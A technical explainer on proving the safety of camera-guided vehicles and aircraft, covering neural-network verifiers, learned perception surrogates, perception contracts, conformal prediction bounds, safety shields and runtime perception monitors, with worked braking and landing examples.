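A proof can cover every state in a range, whereas a test covers only the scenes that somebody set up and a crash rate describes only miles already driven. For a car that uses a camera to decide when to brake, a proof might establish that the car stops in time from any distance between 30 and 60 metres, at any speed below 15 metres a second.

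The proof has to follow the whole closed loop, from the car's state to the image, the braking command and the next state. Engineers can write equations for how a car slows down, and they have the network's weights, but they have no equation that gives the image from the car's state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of all images with a car 5 metres ahead. These images vary with the other car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road, so nobody can define the set mathematically.

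A perception surrogate replaces the camera in the proof. It is usually a network that produces an image from the state and a few extra numbers, called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. Joining the surrogate to the car's network gives a single function from state to command, and the proof covers every image the surrogate can produce. The surrogate does much the same job as the sensor model in a hand-engineered robot. Some researchers call their surrogates world models, but the car does not use them to drive.

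### One cell, one step

In the emergency-braking benchmark that Cai and colleagues introduced, a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The state has two variables, the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres a second. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A second takes that estimate and the true speed, and outputs a braking command u between 0 and 1. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the equations for the state 0.05 seconds later:

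d′ = d − 0.05v

v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The benchmark covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres a second, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. One cell covers distances from 30.0 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 15.0 to 15.3 metres a second. The surrogate supplies the images for every distance in the cell and every permitted setting of the latents. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on the braking command across all these images. Suppose these limits are 0.40 and 0.60.

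The car is now between 30.0 − 0.05 × 15.3 = 29.235 metres and 30.6 − 0.05 × 15.0 = 29.85 metres away. Its deceleration is between 4.69 and 5.77 metres per second squared, so its speed is now between 14.71 and 15.07 metres per second. These distance and speed ranges form a new box that contains every car that started in the cell, whichever of the surrogate's images it received.

The verifier repeats the step from the new box, for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. It proves the cell safe if the upper limit on speed reaches zero while the lower limit on distance is still positive.

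The box also includes states that no car can reach. A car that is now 29.85 metres away must have started at 15.0 metres a second, so it cannot be travelling at 15.07. These extra states never make a proof wrong, but they can make it fail, because the box may touch the obstacle when no real trajectory would.

### Bounds on a single unit

The hardest part of the step is finding the limits on the braking command. Most units in these networks use a simple curve called ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use a small function with one such unit:

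f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3

Let x be any number from 0 to 1. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each stage. The input to ReLU runs from −1 to 1, its output from 0 to 1, and f(x) from 3 to 4. If the next layer computes f(x) − x, the method gives a range of 2 to 4, but the true range is 2.5 to 3. The computed range is too wide because the method treats f(x) and x as independent, although f(x) depends on x.

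Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by tracking straight lines instead of numbers. When a ReLU's input z runs from −1 to 1, its output lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting z = 2x − 1 gives

α(2x − 1) + 3 ≤ f(x) ≤ x + 3

Subtracting x from the upper line leaves 3. The lower line becomes α(2x − 1) + 3 − x, which is 2.5 everywhere if α is 0.5 but drops to 2 at one end if α is 0 or 1. With the best slope, 0.5, the method finds the true range, 2.5 to 3.

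In a large network the lines are rarely exact, and each unit whose input may change sign has its own slope. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, a verifier can split the problem, an approach known as branch and bound. The unit in the example is exactly a straight line on either side of x = 0.5, so splitting there gives two smaller problems that need no approximation.

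The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and won the field's 2026 competition. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the limit may count as valid or invalid depending on how a computer runs the network.

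Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on their own braking system in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Simple intervals took 0.13 seconds per box and left the car's safety margin uncertain by 1.96 metres on average. A fast version of linear bounds took 1.85 seconds and reduced this to 0.62 metres. A fuller version took 98 seconds and reduced it to 0.23 metres.

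### From a runway to 10,000 braking cells

Katz, Corso and colleagues developed the method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. The state was the aircraft's sideways position and heading error. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels and trained a surrogate on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The surrogate was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from the originals. To make verification practical, they trained a smaller network to imitate the generator.

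The proof divided the states into 16,384 cells. It showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting position there, for every image the surrogate could produce, provided the heading error was fairly small. If the aircraft started within 10 degrees of the right heading, it would settle near the centre within 16 seconds.

This was forward analysis, which starts from a set of states and calculates where they can lead. After each step, Katz and colleagues expanded the new box to include the whole of every cell it overlapped. The braking box above overlaps four cells, which together run from 28.8 to 30.0 metres and from 14.7 to 15.3 metres a second. The next step would therefore start from a region twice as wide in both variables.

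Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several copies of the loop into one large network, so that the verifier could bound two or three steps together and expand the result only at the end. They also tracked how the command depends on the state within each step. On the runway, these changes shrank the final set from 661 cells to 240.

On the braking benchmark, expanding the box after every step proved no cell safe, not even those where the car was almost stationary and nearly 60 metres from the obstacle. At 0.3 metres a second, the car moves 1.5 centimetres in one step, which is enough to enter the next cell. The method then allows it to be anywhere in that cell, including the far edge, so in the calculation the car can advance 0.6 metres in each 0.05-second step, or 12 metres a second, until it hits the obstacle. Bounding two steps together proved 384 cells safe, and bounding three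 proved 2,669. Simulation found 3,463 unsafe cells, and the other 3,868 remained undecided.

Cai and colleagues also found that a less responsive controller was easier to verify, so a higher share of provably safe cells is not evidence that a car is safer. When the controller acted five times a second instead of 20, the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4 per cent, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 3.5 per cent because the proof needed fewer steps.

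Akinwande and colleagues resolved the whole grayscale benchmark with the same surrogate. They first simulated thousands of starting points in each cell to look for a collision, then applied forward analysis to the remaining cells. Where that failed, they used refinement, which divides a cell into up to 36 smaller ones (144 in three difficult cases) and requires a proof for each. They also used symbolic analysis, which bounds several steps together, as Cai and colleagues had done.

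The last method was backward analysis, which starts from the collision and finds every state that could lead to it. If the box from forward analysis contains none of those states at some intermediate step, the verifier doesn't have to follow the car until it stops. This avoids many of the later steps, where forward bounds become loosest.

| What decided the cell | Grayscale benchmark | Colour benchmark |
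|---|---|---|
| Simulation found a collision | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis proved it safe | 2,208 | 305 |
| Refinement and tuned slopes proved it safe | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis proved it safe | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis proved it safe | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

The grayscale proof took 1,043 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). About 1,030 of those hours were used on cells the earlier method had left undecided. The colour benchmark has used 550 GPU-hours so far, and nearly all its undecided cells have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

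Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe even with perfect perception. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres a second. At that deceleration, no controller could stop the car in time from about 32 per cent of the states in the grid. The 3,464 unsafe grayscale cells make up 34.6 per cent of the grid, and some of them also contain safe states. The controller therefore seems to brake almost as well as the car's physics allow when given the surrogate's images.

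### How far the method scales

A colour image in the benchmark has 1,024 pixels, while eight 5-megapixel cameras together deliver about 39,000 times as many. The number of state variables is an even tighter limit. Adding a pedestrian's position and velocity on a flat road, at the same 100 steps per variable, would increase the number of cells from 10,000 to a trillion.

Geng and colleagues encountered this problem when they let the strength of the brakes and the car's basic deceleration vary as well as its distance and speed. Their starting range was narrow, from 6 to 8 metres and from 6.0 to 6.4 metres a second, but their best method still left 55.55 per cent of it undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. They traced most of the looseness to the surrogate and the controller, and much less to the equations of motion.

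The design of the perception network matters too. Cai and colleagues' colour system used attention, which weighs each part of an image against the others. Verifiers cannot yet bound attention efficiently, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced that network with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the image. They then gave three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each.

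| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proven safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The largest network estimated distance more than twice as accurately as the others but was by far the slowest to verify. If every cell took as long as those ten, proving the 6,500 or so cells where simulation found no collision would take about 6,300 GPU-hours. Designers may have to choose between the most accurate network and one they can verify. Even the largest of the three is tiny compared with the networks in a vision-language-action model, which can have billions of parameters.

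### Whether the surrogate matches the camera

The proof holds for the surrogate, but no theorem connects any of these learned surrogates to a real camera. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers on robots and other computer-controlled physical systems and found that they are often vague about the sensing and perception assumptions on which such guarantees depend.

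For the braking car, the simplest sufficient assumption is that the surrogate can produce every image the camera will deliver. Taken literally, this is almost certainly false, because the grayscale surrogate computes its images from only five numbers, the distance and four latents. Its images are therefore a tiny fraction of all possible 1,024-pixel images, and a real photograph will hardly ever match one exactly.

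Katz and colleagues recognised this problem and measured how far each training image was from the closest image their surrogate could produce. They found that one version of the surrogate had failed to learn the dashes on the runway's centre line. But this method can only detect failures to reproduce the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway. They also narrowed the range of each latent from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding that the extreme values often produced distorted images. This probably made the surrogate more realistic, but it reduced the set of images that the proof covers.

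The most complete proof relies on one of the least realistic surrogates. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator frames using a structural similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. The surrogate behind the fully resolved grayscale benchmark scored 0.449, while their own colour surrogate, whose proof is unfinished, scored 0.823. The comparison may favour their surrogate because they trained it on frames from the same set of simulated drives as the test frames. The training data for the older surrogate are unpublished. All the frames came from a driving simulator, whose images also differ from those of a real camera.

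The proof requires only that the real image lead to a braking command within the limits that the verifier calculated, even if no generated image matches it exactly. Geng and colleagues therefore trained their surrogate partly by penalising any difference between the controller's commands for the real and generated images. On their braking system, the average difference was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a proof requires a limit on the worst case, which an average does not provide. Giving this penalty too much weight also makes the surrogate fit one particular controller and reproduce the images less accurately.

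Perception contracts bound the error directly. The guarantee in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) depends on a statistical test of the model in each new environment.

### Latents with a physical meaning

Researchers disagree about what the latents should be. In a GAN they are random numbers with no fixed meaning. The grayscale braking surrogate lets each one vary by ±0.01, but nobody can say what weather or lighting that range covers. Geng and colleagues argue that such latents also make the bounds needlessly loose, because the verifier has to cover images the camera would never produce. They removed the latents, so each state gives exactly one image. Across four simulated systems, this made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

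Akinwande and colleagues object that a surrogate without latents cannot represent changes in the environment. A proof based on one image per state covers only one kind of lighting, but the real car will meet many. They kept a latent in their colour surrogate but made it represent a physical quantity, the sun's height, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The proof allows this height to change at every step, so it covers a fixed sun as well as changes far faster than could really occur.

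This narrows the gap because engineers can compare the range with the operational design domain and see that it includes low sun but has no variable for rain, smoke or a different vehicle ahead. They can also photograph the scene with the sun at 10 degrees and compare the photograph with the surrogate's image, which they could not do for a latent value of 0.01. But if the surrogate draws glare badly at 10 degrees, the proof for that angle still applies to the wrong images.

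For some simple objects, designers can build the surrogate without learning it from data. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives the surrogate's parameters from the geometry of the camera and a known flat target. Engineers can check that geometry with a ruler, which is harder to do for objects with more complex shapes, such as pedestrians.

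### What the proof leaves open inside the network

A safety proof of this kind doesn't directly establish anything about what the network represents internally. The verifier calculates limits on the values of the units inside the network, but a unit that stays between −1 and 1 could represent distance, sunlight or a mixture of the two. The car can also be provably safe when its world model is inaccurate. A car whose network overestimates every distance beyond 50 metres may still stop in time if the estimates improve as it gets closer.

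Engineers can prove properties of the world model if part of it has a fixed meaning. The perception network in the braking benchmark outputs a distance in metres, so a verifier could check whether that estimate stays within, say, 2 metres of the true distance for every image from the surrogate. A network that maps pixels directly to a command has no distance estimate to check.

A linear probe is mathematically just another layer, so a verifier can bound its output like any other layer's. The verifier could then guarantee a limit on the probe's error across every image the surrogate camera model can produce, which is stronger than a good score on a sample. This guarantee still would not show that the network uses the information the probe reads to decide when to brake.

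## Bounding perception errors with contracts and statistics

A safety proof for a camera-guided car can leave out the images. Engineers work out how far perception can err before the car is in danger, and these limits form a perception contract. They then prove that the car is safe while the errors stay within the limits, and test whether the errors do stay within them. The perception network only has to run on test images, so the method suits networks that are far too large for a proof with a surrogate camera. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an early version, built from safety requirements, perception data and an analysis of the programs that use perception's output.

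### How much error a braking car can tolerate

A contract M gives each true state x a set M(x) of outputs that perception may produce there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state x, and in every environment the contract covers, the real module's output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop stays safe whichever output from M(x) perception produces at each step.

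If both conditions hold, the real system is safe, because the proof covers every output its perception can produce. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to stop. Every 0.05 seconds, or 0.5 metres of travel, its software checks the estimated distance to the obstacle and brakes if the estimate is 8 metres or less.

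Let e be the largest amount by which perception may overstate the distance. In the worst case, the true distance at one check is just over 8 − e, the estimate is just over 8, and the car doesn't brake. By the next check, the true distance is just over 7.5 − e. Every permitted estimate is now below 8, so the car brakes. It stops in time if 7.5 − e is at least 6.25, so e can be at most 1.25 metres. M(d) is then the set of all estimates up to d + 1.25.

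This contract gives the perception team a numerical target, which a requirement on the car's behaviour alone does not. It also specifies perception without defining a pedestrian or any other object. If the network misses an obstacle completely, its distance estimate is effectively infinite, which breaks the contract. Someone still has to decide what counts as an obstacle, but they can do that by placing a dummy on a test track and measuring the distance.

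The tolerance depends on the whole car, so it changes when the brakes, speed or software change.

| Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Estimate at which the car brakes (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Allowed overstatement (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 7.14 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 7.56 | None |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 6.25 | 3.25 |

At 11 metres a second, even perfect perception could not prevent a collision, because the car travels 0.55 metres between checks and may start braking with only 7.45 metres left. Braking when the estimated distance is 10 metres makes the contract easier to meet but stops the car earlier than necessary.

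The contract also allows some very poor perception. A network that always reported an obstacle one metre ahead would satisfy it, but the car would never move. To prevent this, designers need a second limit, on how far perception may understate the distance.

In other states, the contract is stricter than necessary. At a true distance of 3 metres, an estimate of 8 metres would still make the car brake, although it overstates the distance by 5 metres. The most permissive safe contract requires only that the estimate be 8 metres or less whenever the true distance is 6.75 metres or less. For more complex systems, the most permissive contract may be too complicated to express in a simple logic.

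For a network that maps pixels directly to a braking command, engineers could instead write a contract for the command, requiring full braking at 6.75 metres or less. That would constrain what the car does without specifying what the network represents.

### Contracts for lane keeping

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, wrote software that finds contracts automatically. They tried it on a simulated electric car that follows a lane 4 metres wide at about 2.8 metres a second. From each camera image, a network called LaneNet and some geometry estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane, d, and its heading error, ψ. The controller then steers by the angle

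ψ + arctan(0.45d / speed)

up to a limit. To prove the car safe, the researchers used the quantity √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, and required that it never increase. The controller meets this requirement when perception is perfect.

With a real network, the requirement was too strict near the centre. If the car is 5 centimetres to the right of the centre and the network places it 5 centimetres to the left, the controller steers about half a degree further right. Astorga and colleagues therefore allowed the quantity to increase as long as it stayed below 1. A car that starts up to 1.2 metres off centre and 15 degrees off course then stays within about 1.23 metres of the centre, which keeps it inside the lane edge at 2 metres from the centre.

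Their software divides the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and searches for a contract in each. A learning program generates a formula that covers the estimates the network made on the training images from that region. A solver then searches for an estimate that the formula allows but that would break the safety requirement. If it finds one, the learning program generates a new formula that excludes it. One resulting contract is a nested rule with thresholds such as 0.163 and 0.859. People can read such a rule, but the researchers doubt anyone could easily have written it.

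The solver approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so for some contracts it returned only false counterexamples, which the formula already excluded. The researchers accepted these contracts but acknowledged that they had not technically proved them safe.

The search also showed that the car was unsafe near the edge of the lane when it faced away from the centre, because LaneNet often failed there and the controller drove the car off the road. For such regions, the researchers looked for contracts that covered only the images on which the network had done well enough. Such a contract describes what perception ought to do there, and the network already breaks it on some training images.

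Their other system was a farm robot that drives between rows of maize 0.76 metres apart. It must stay within 0.38 metres of the midline between the rows and within 30 degrees of the right heading, because otherwise it hits the crop or its camera faces the plants. The researchers report that the contracts for both vehicles also fitted new images collected while the vehicles drove themselves.

Checking estimates against a contract can reveal faults even when a test drive ends safely. Suppose the braking car approaches a dummy at 5 metres a second, and perception reports a distance of 8.5 metres when the true distance is 6.5. The car brakes a few frames later and stops easily, since it needs only 1.6 metres at that speed. But the estimate broke the contract, and the same error at 10 metres a second would have caused a collision.

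### The light in which an aircraft can land

Li and colleagues applied contracts to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground, and the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The researchers varied the ambient brightness from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun from about −6 to 34 degrees.

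In their method, M(x) is a ball. A regression on sampled images sets its centre, which is the typical estimate in state x, and a second regression sets a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the estimates. Another program calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if perception returned any value in the ball. If it could leave the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, and fits the contract again.

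After 12 rounds, it had a contract that kept every calculated path inside the boxes. The lighting conditions that remained formed an irregular set that a designer would have been unlikely to guess in advance. Perception was generally poor when the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also failed in nearly normal light when the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees, because glare hid the points on the runway. At the same sun angles, perception worked reliably in ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

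They also studied a drone that flies through a series of gates, using a simulator built from photographs of their laboratory.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Fog, ambient light |
| Target share of estimates within the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Measured share | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share in new simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
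| Safe flights in the approved conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm found no contract for the landing aircraft when starting heights ranged from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. It returned a set of starting positions and lighting conditions, and all 30 simulated flights from that set left the boxes.

### Conformance is tested, not proved

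Engineers can prove correctness, since it is a mathematical claim about equations of motion. Conformance "cannot be formally proven", according to Astorga and colleagues, because nobody can specify which images belong to which true state. Engineers can only sample images and count how many estimates fall within the contract.

Li and colleagues used a standard inequality to choose the number of samples. If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least

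p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

They took 40,000 samples for the landing contract and set δ at 0.001. The square root is then 0.009, so a measured share of 92.4 per cent would imply a true share of at least 91.5 per cent. Strictly, the inequality requires the contract to be fixed before sampling, but the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples, this probably makes little difference to the bound, and checking the contract on a fresh set would remove the doubt.

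The larger difficulty is that the safety theorem holds only if every estimate satisfies the contract. Of about 30,000 estimates from the 30 new flights, 98.6 per cent did, which leaves about 14 violations per flight, so the theorem does not cover a typical flight. One flight left the region that the program had calculated, although it stayed within the required boxes. All 30 landed safely, presumably because the aircraft can recover from a brief error, but this is only evidence from testing, and 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

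### A bound on each estimate

A contract starts from the true state, but a moving car has only an estimate and must work out from it what the true state could be. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a network trained to output a set of possible true positions for a small drone's landing pad. These sets missed the real position in fewer than 0.2 per cent of test cases. Conformal prediction is a simpler method that works with any perception network and doesn't require a second one.

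Engineers first collect n calibration examples, which the network did not see in training and for which they know the true distance. For each one, they calculate the size of the error, |d̂ − d|, where d̂ is the estimate and d is the true distance. They sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as the bound q, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the miss rate they will accept. For the next example,

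P( |d̂ − d| ≤ q ) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 95 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. Suppose that error is 0.9 metres. When the network estimates a distance of 20 metres, the car assumes that the true distance is between 19.1 and 20.9 metres. Since 0.9 metres is below the braking car's limit of 1.25 metres, at least 95 per cent of estimates should satisfy the contract.

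If nothing distinguishes the new example from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the smallest 95. This argument does not depend on how the network works or on what pattern its errors follow.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples was equally likely beforehand. One randomly chosen frame from each of 100 similar drives would meet this condition, but 99 consecutive frames from one sunny drive followed by a frame from a rainy night would not.

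The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 90 per cent of frames are taken in daytime and the bound holds for 99 per cent of those. It could then hold for only 59 per cent of night frames and still hold for 95 per cent overall. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately if they think to make the distinction and have enough examples of each.

### From one frame to a whole drive

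A miss rate of 5 per cent applies to a single frame, but the braking car processes 200 frames in ten seconds. The usual upper bound on the chance of at least one miss is the union bound, which adds up the miss rates of the individual frames. Here it gives 200 × 0.05 = 10, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

If each frame has a 5 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss in 200 frames depends on how the misses are related. If they are independent, the chance of no miss is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. If they always occur together, because one strange object confuses the network throughout the drive, the chance of any miss could be as low as 5 per cent. Conformal prediction does not show which case applies.

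To limit the chance of any miss in 200 frames to 5 per cent with the union bound, α has to be 0.00025. This requires at least 3,999 calibration examples. With exactly that many, the error bound is the largest error among them, so one unusually large error could make the bound too wide to be useful.

Engineers can instead treat each drive as one example and use its largest error. With 99 calibration drives, the 95th smallest of those errors bounds the error in every frame of a new drive with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The new drive must be exchangeable with the calibration drives, which may not be true if the car changes its behaviour in response to the bound. Errors above the bound on one drive in 20 would also be far too frequent on the road, unless most of them were harmless.

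### Choosing actions that suit every possible state

To find out how often missed detections cause harm, researchers have to follow the robot through many steps. They can do this with a Markov model, which lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each state to every other. If the model also includes a choice of actions for the robot, it is a Markov decision process.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) combined such a model with conformal prediction in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their example was an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft in a simulator. They divided the aircraft's distance from the line into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. For each image, conformal prediction returns a set of states that should include the true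 one.

The shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, calculates for each state and action the lowest achievable chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within the next few steps. It allows the action only if that chance is at most a limit λ. When conformal prediction returns several states, the shield allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them. If the robot could be slightly or far to the left of the line, steering right suits both states. If it could be at either edge, there may be no acceptable action. The researchers call this being stuck and leave the response open. The robot might take another picture, stop, or alert a person.

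The experiments compared coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent. Higher coverage reduced the chance of failure, partly because the robot got stuck more often. At 95 per cent, the robot completed more runs than one whose shield used a single estimate, but at the higher levels it generally completed fewer. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

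The proven guarantee is much weaker than the design might suggest. For a robot with perfect perception that starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the chance of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

At λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, this limit is 41 per cent after five steps and 96 per cent after 30. They leave a corresponding guarantee for imperfect perception to future work, and even the single-step guarantee is unproven.

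To get their results for imperfect perception, the researchers counted how often the network produced each set of possible states when given test images of each true state. A program called PRISM then calculated the chance of failure from those rates. This is a probabilistic abstraction of perception, because it replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. It treats errors in successive steps as independent once the true state is known, much as an occupancy grid treats repeated readings of a wall. The table was built from about 825 images, or 55 per state, so an error that occurs once in 200 images of a given state would be missing from it about three times in four.

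### Allowing for uncertain error rates

An interval Markov model deals with small samples by storing a range for each probability. If a certain error occurs in 10 of 200 images, the measured rate is 5 per cent, but with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is between 2.4 and 9 per cent. A program then finds the combination of rates within these ranges that is worst for safety.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, published in August 2025, builds its guarantee on such a model. The guarantee has two levels:

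P_data [ P_run(safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability concerns what will happen in a run, and the outer one concerns whether the data accurately reflected the error rates. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.31, engineers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that a run has at least a 69 per cent chance of being safe.

In the first case study, a simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The study simulated perception with random errors in the target's estimated position instead of using a camera. The researchers divided the area into 576 cells and took 200 estimates in each. The proven chance of success was at least 0.69 from the corner at (0, 0) and at least 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5). In simulation, the agent succeeded every time.

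Part of that gap comes from the size of the cells. In a separate comparison, reducing their width from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the proven chance from 0.036 to 0.695 with the same agent. The 95 per cent confidence may also be overstated. The published algorithm adjusts for the number of possible estimates within a cell but apparently not for the number of cells, and the chance that at least one cell has a wrong range grows with each added cell.

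The second case study did use images. A small car in a valley has to build up speed to reach the top of a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy pictures. The proven chance of success was 0.9991 from each of two starting states. In both, the car was close to the goal and already moving at or near its top speed, so it needed only about three or four more steps. Building the model took about five minutes for two state variables, and the researchers name scalability as the method's main limitation.

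### When conditions change

A bound calculated in one set of conditions can fail in another without warning. Suppose a network's errors follow a bell curve, engineers set a 95 per cent bound in clear weather, and fog doubles every error. The bound then covers only 67 per cent of estimates, but the car still reports the same range around each distance.

Recalibration is the simplest remedy. A few hundred examples from foggy drives are enough for a new 95 per cent bound, as long as someone can measure the true distances. If the new conditions are a different mixture of familiar ones, engineers can reweight the old errors instead. For example, if fog is five times as common in the new city, each foggy example gets five times its original weight. Reweighting doesn't help with conditions absent from the calibration data.

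A shield can itself cause a distribution shift. Scarbro and colleagues note that the calibration data would initially come from a robot that chooses its actions at random, while the shielded robot will visit different states and record different images. They propose running the shielded robot in simulation, collecting new calibration data, rebuilding the shield and repeating. They have not yet investigated whether this would establish the guarantee.

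*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* measures the shift directly. Engineers collect runs in the new environment, estimate each cell's new error rates, and calculate the probability that those rates fall within the old ranges. The table shows some results for the agent with the target, where the researchers created the shift by adding a constant error to the estimates.

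| Constant error added | Successful runs | Confidence that the old model still applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four sets of runs) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The method separated these cases perfectly, but they were easy to separate, since the agent was already failing about half the time at the smallest shift in the table. The researchers left out shifts between 0 and 2.45, where engineers would most need the answer, because they could not determine whether the old model still applied. The confidence figures are medians over all the cells, so half of the cells may have lower values. The formal guarantee applies to the lowest value, a more cautious choice that the researchers found too sensitive to cells with little data.

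A change in conditions affects whether perception meets its contract, but not the proof that the system is correct when it does. If a company moves its braking car to a foggy city, the limit of 1.25 metres still applies, and the engineers only have to test whether perception meets it there. If the company fits weaker brakes, the engineers have to recalculate the limit and compare it with the errors they have already recorded.

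Engineers can also use a contract to derive the operational design domain, by restricting the system to the conditions in which the contract holds. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) did this for a landing aircraft in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, with the stronger requirement that the aircraft's deviation from its planned path keep shrinking until it is less than 3.6 metres. They used simulator images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow, and found a set of acceptable conditions for each type of image. But each set is defined by only two variables, so it doesn't show whether the aircraft can land with a dirty lens or on a repainted runway. Some contract violations will therefore occur in use, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts to correct perception while the system is running.

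## Checking perception while the robot runs

A moving car cannot check its distance estimates against a contract, because it would need the true distance. It has to rely on indirect evidence that perception has gone wrong. A runtime monitor is a component that gathers such evidence while the robot operates and uses it to raise an alarm, correct an estimate or take over the controls.

Every monitor has to balance missed failures against false alarms. Researchers often summarise this balance with AUROC, the probability that the monitor assigns a higher failure score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

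### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution detector compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. One version turns each lidar scan into a vector and measures its distance from the 50 most similar vectors in the training set. The method requires only the training data and a measure of similarity, not a list of hazards or a definition of a pedestrian.

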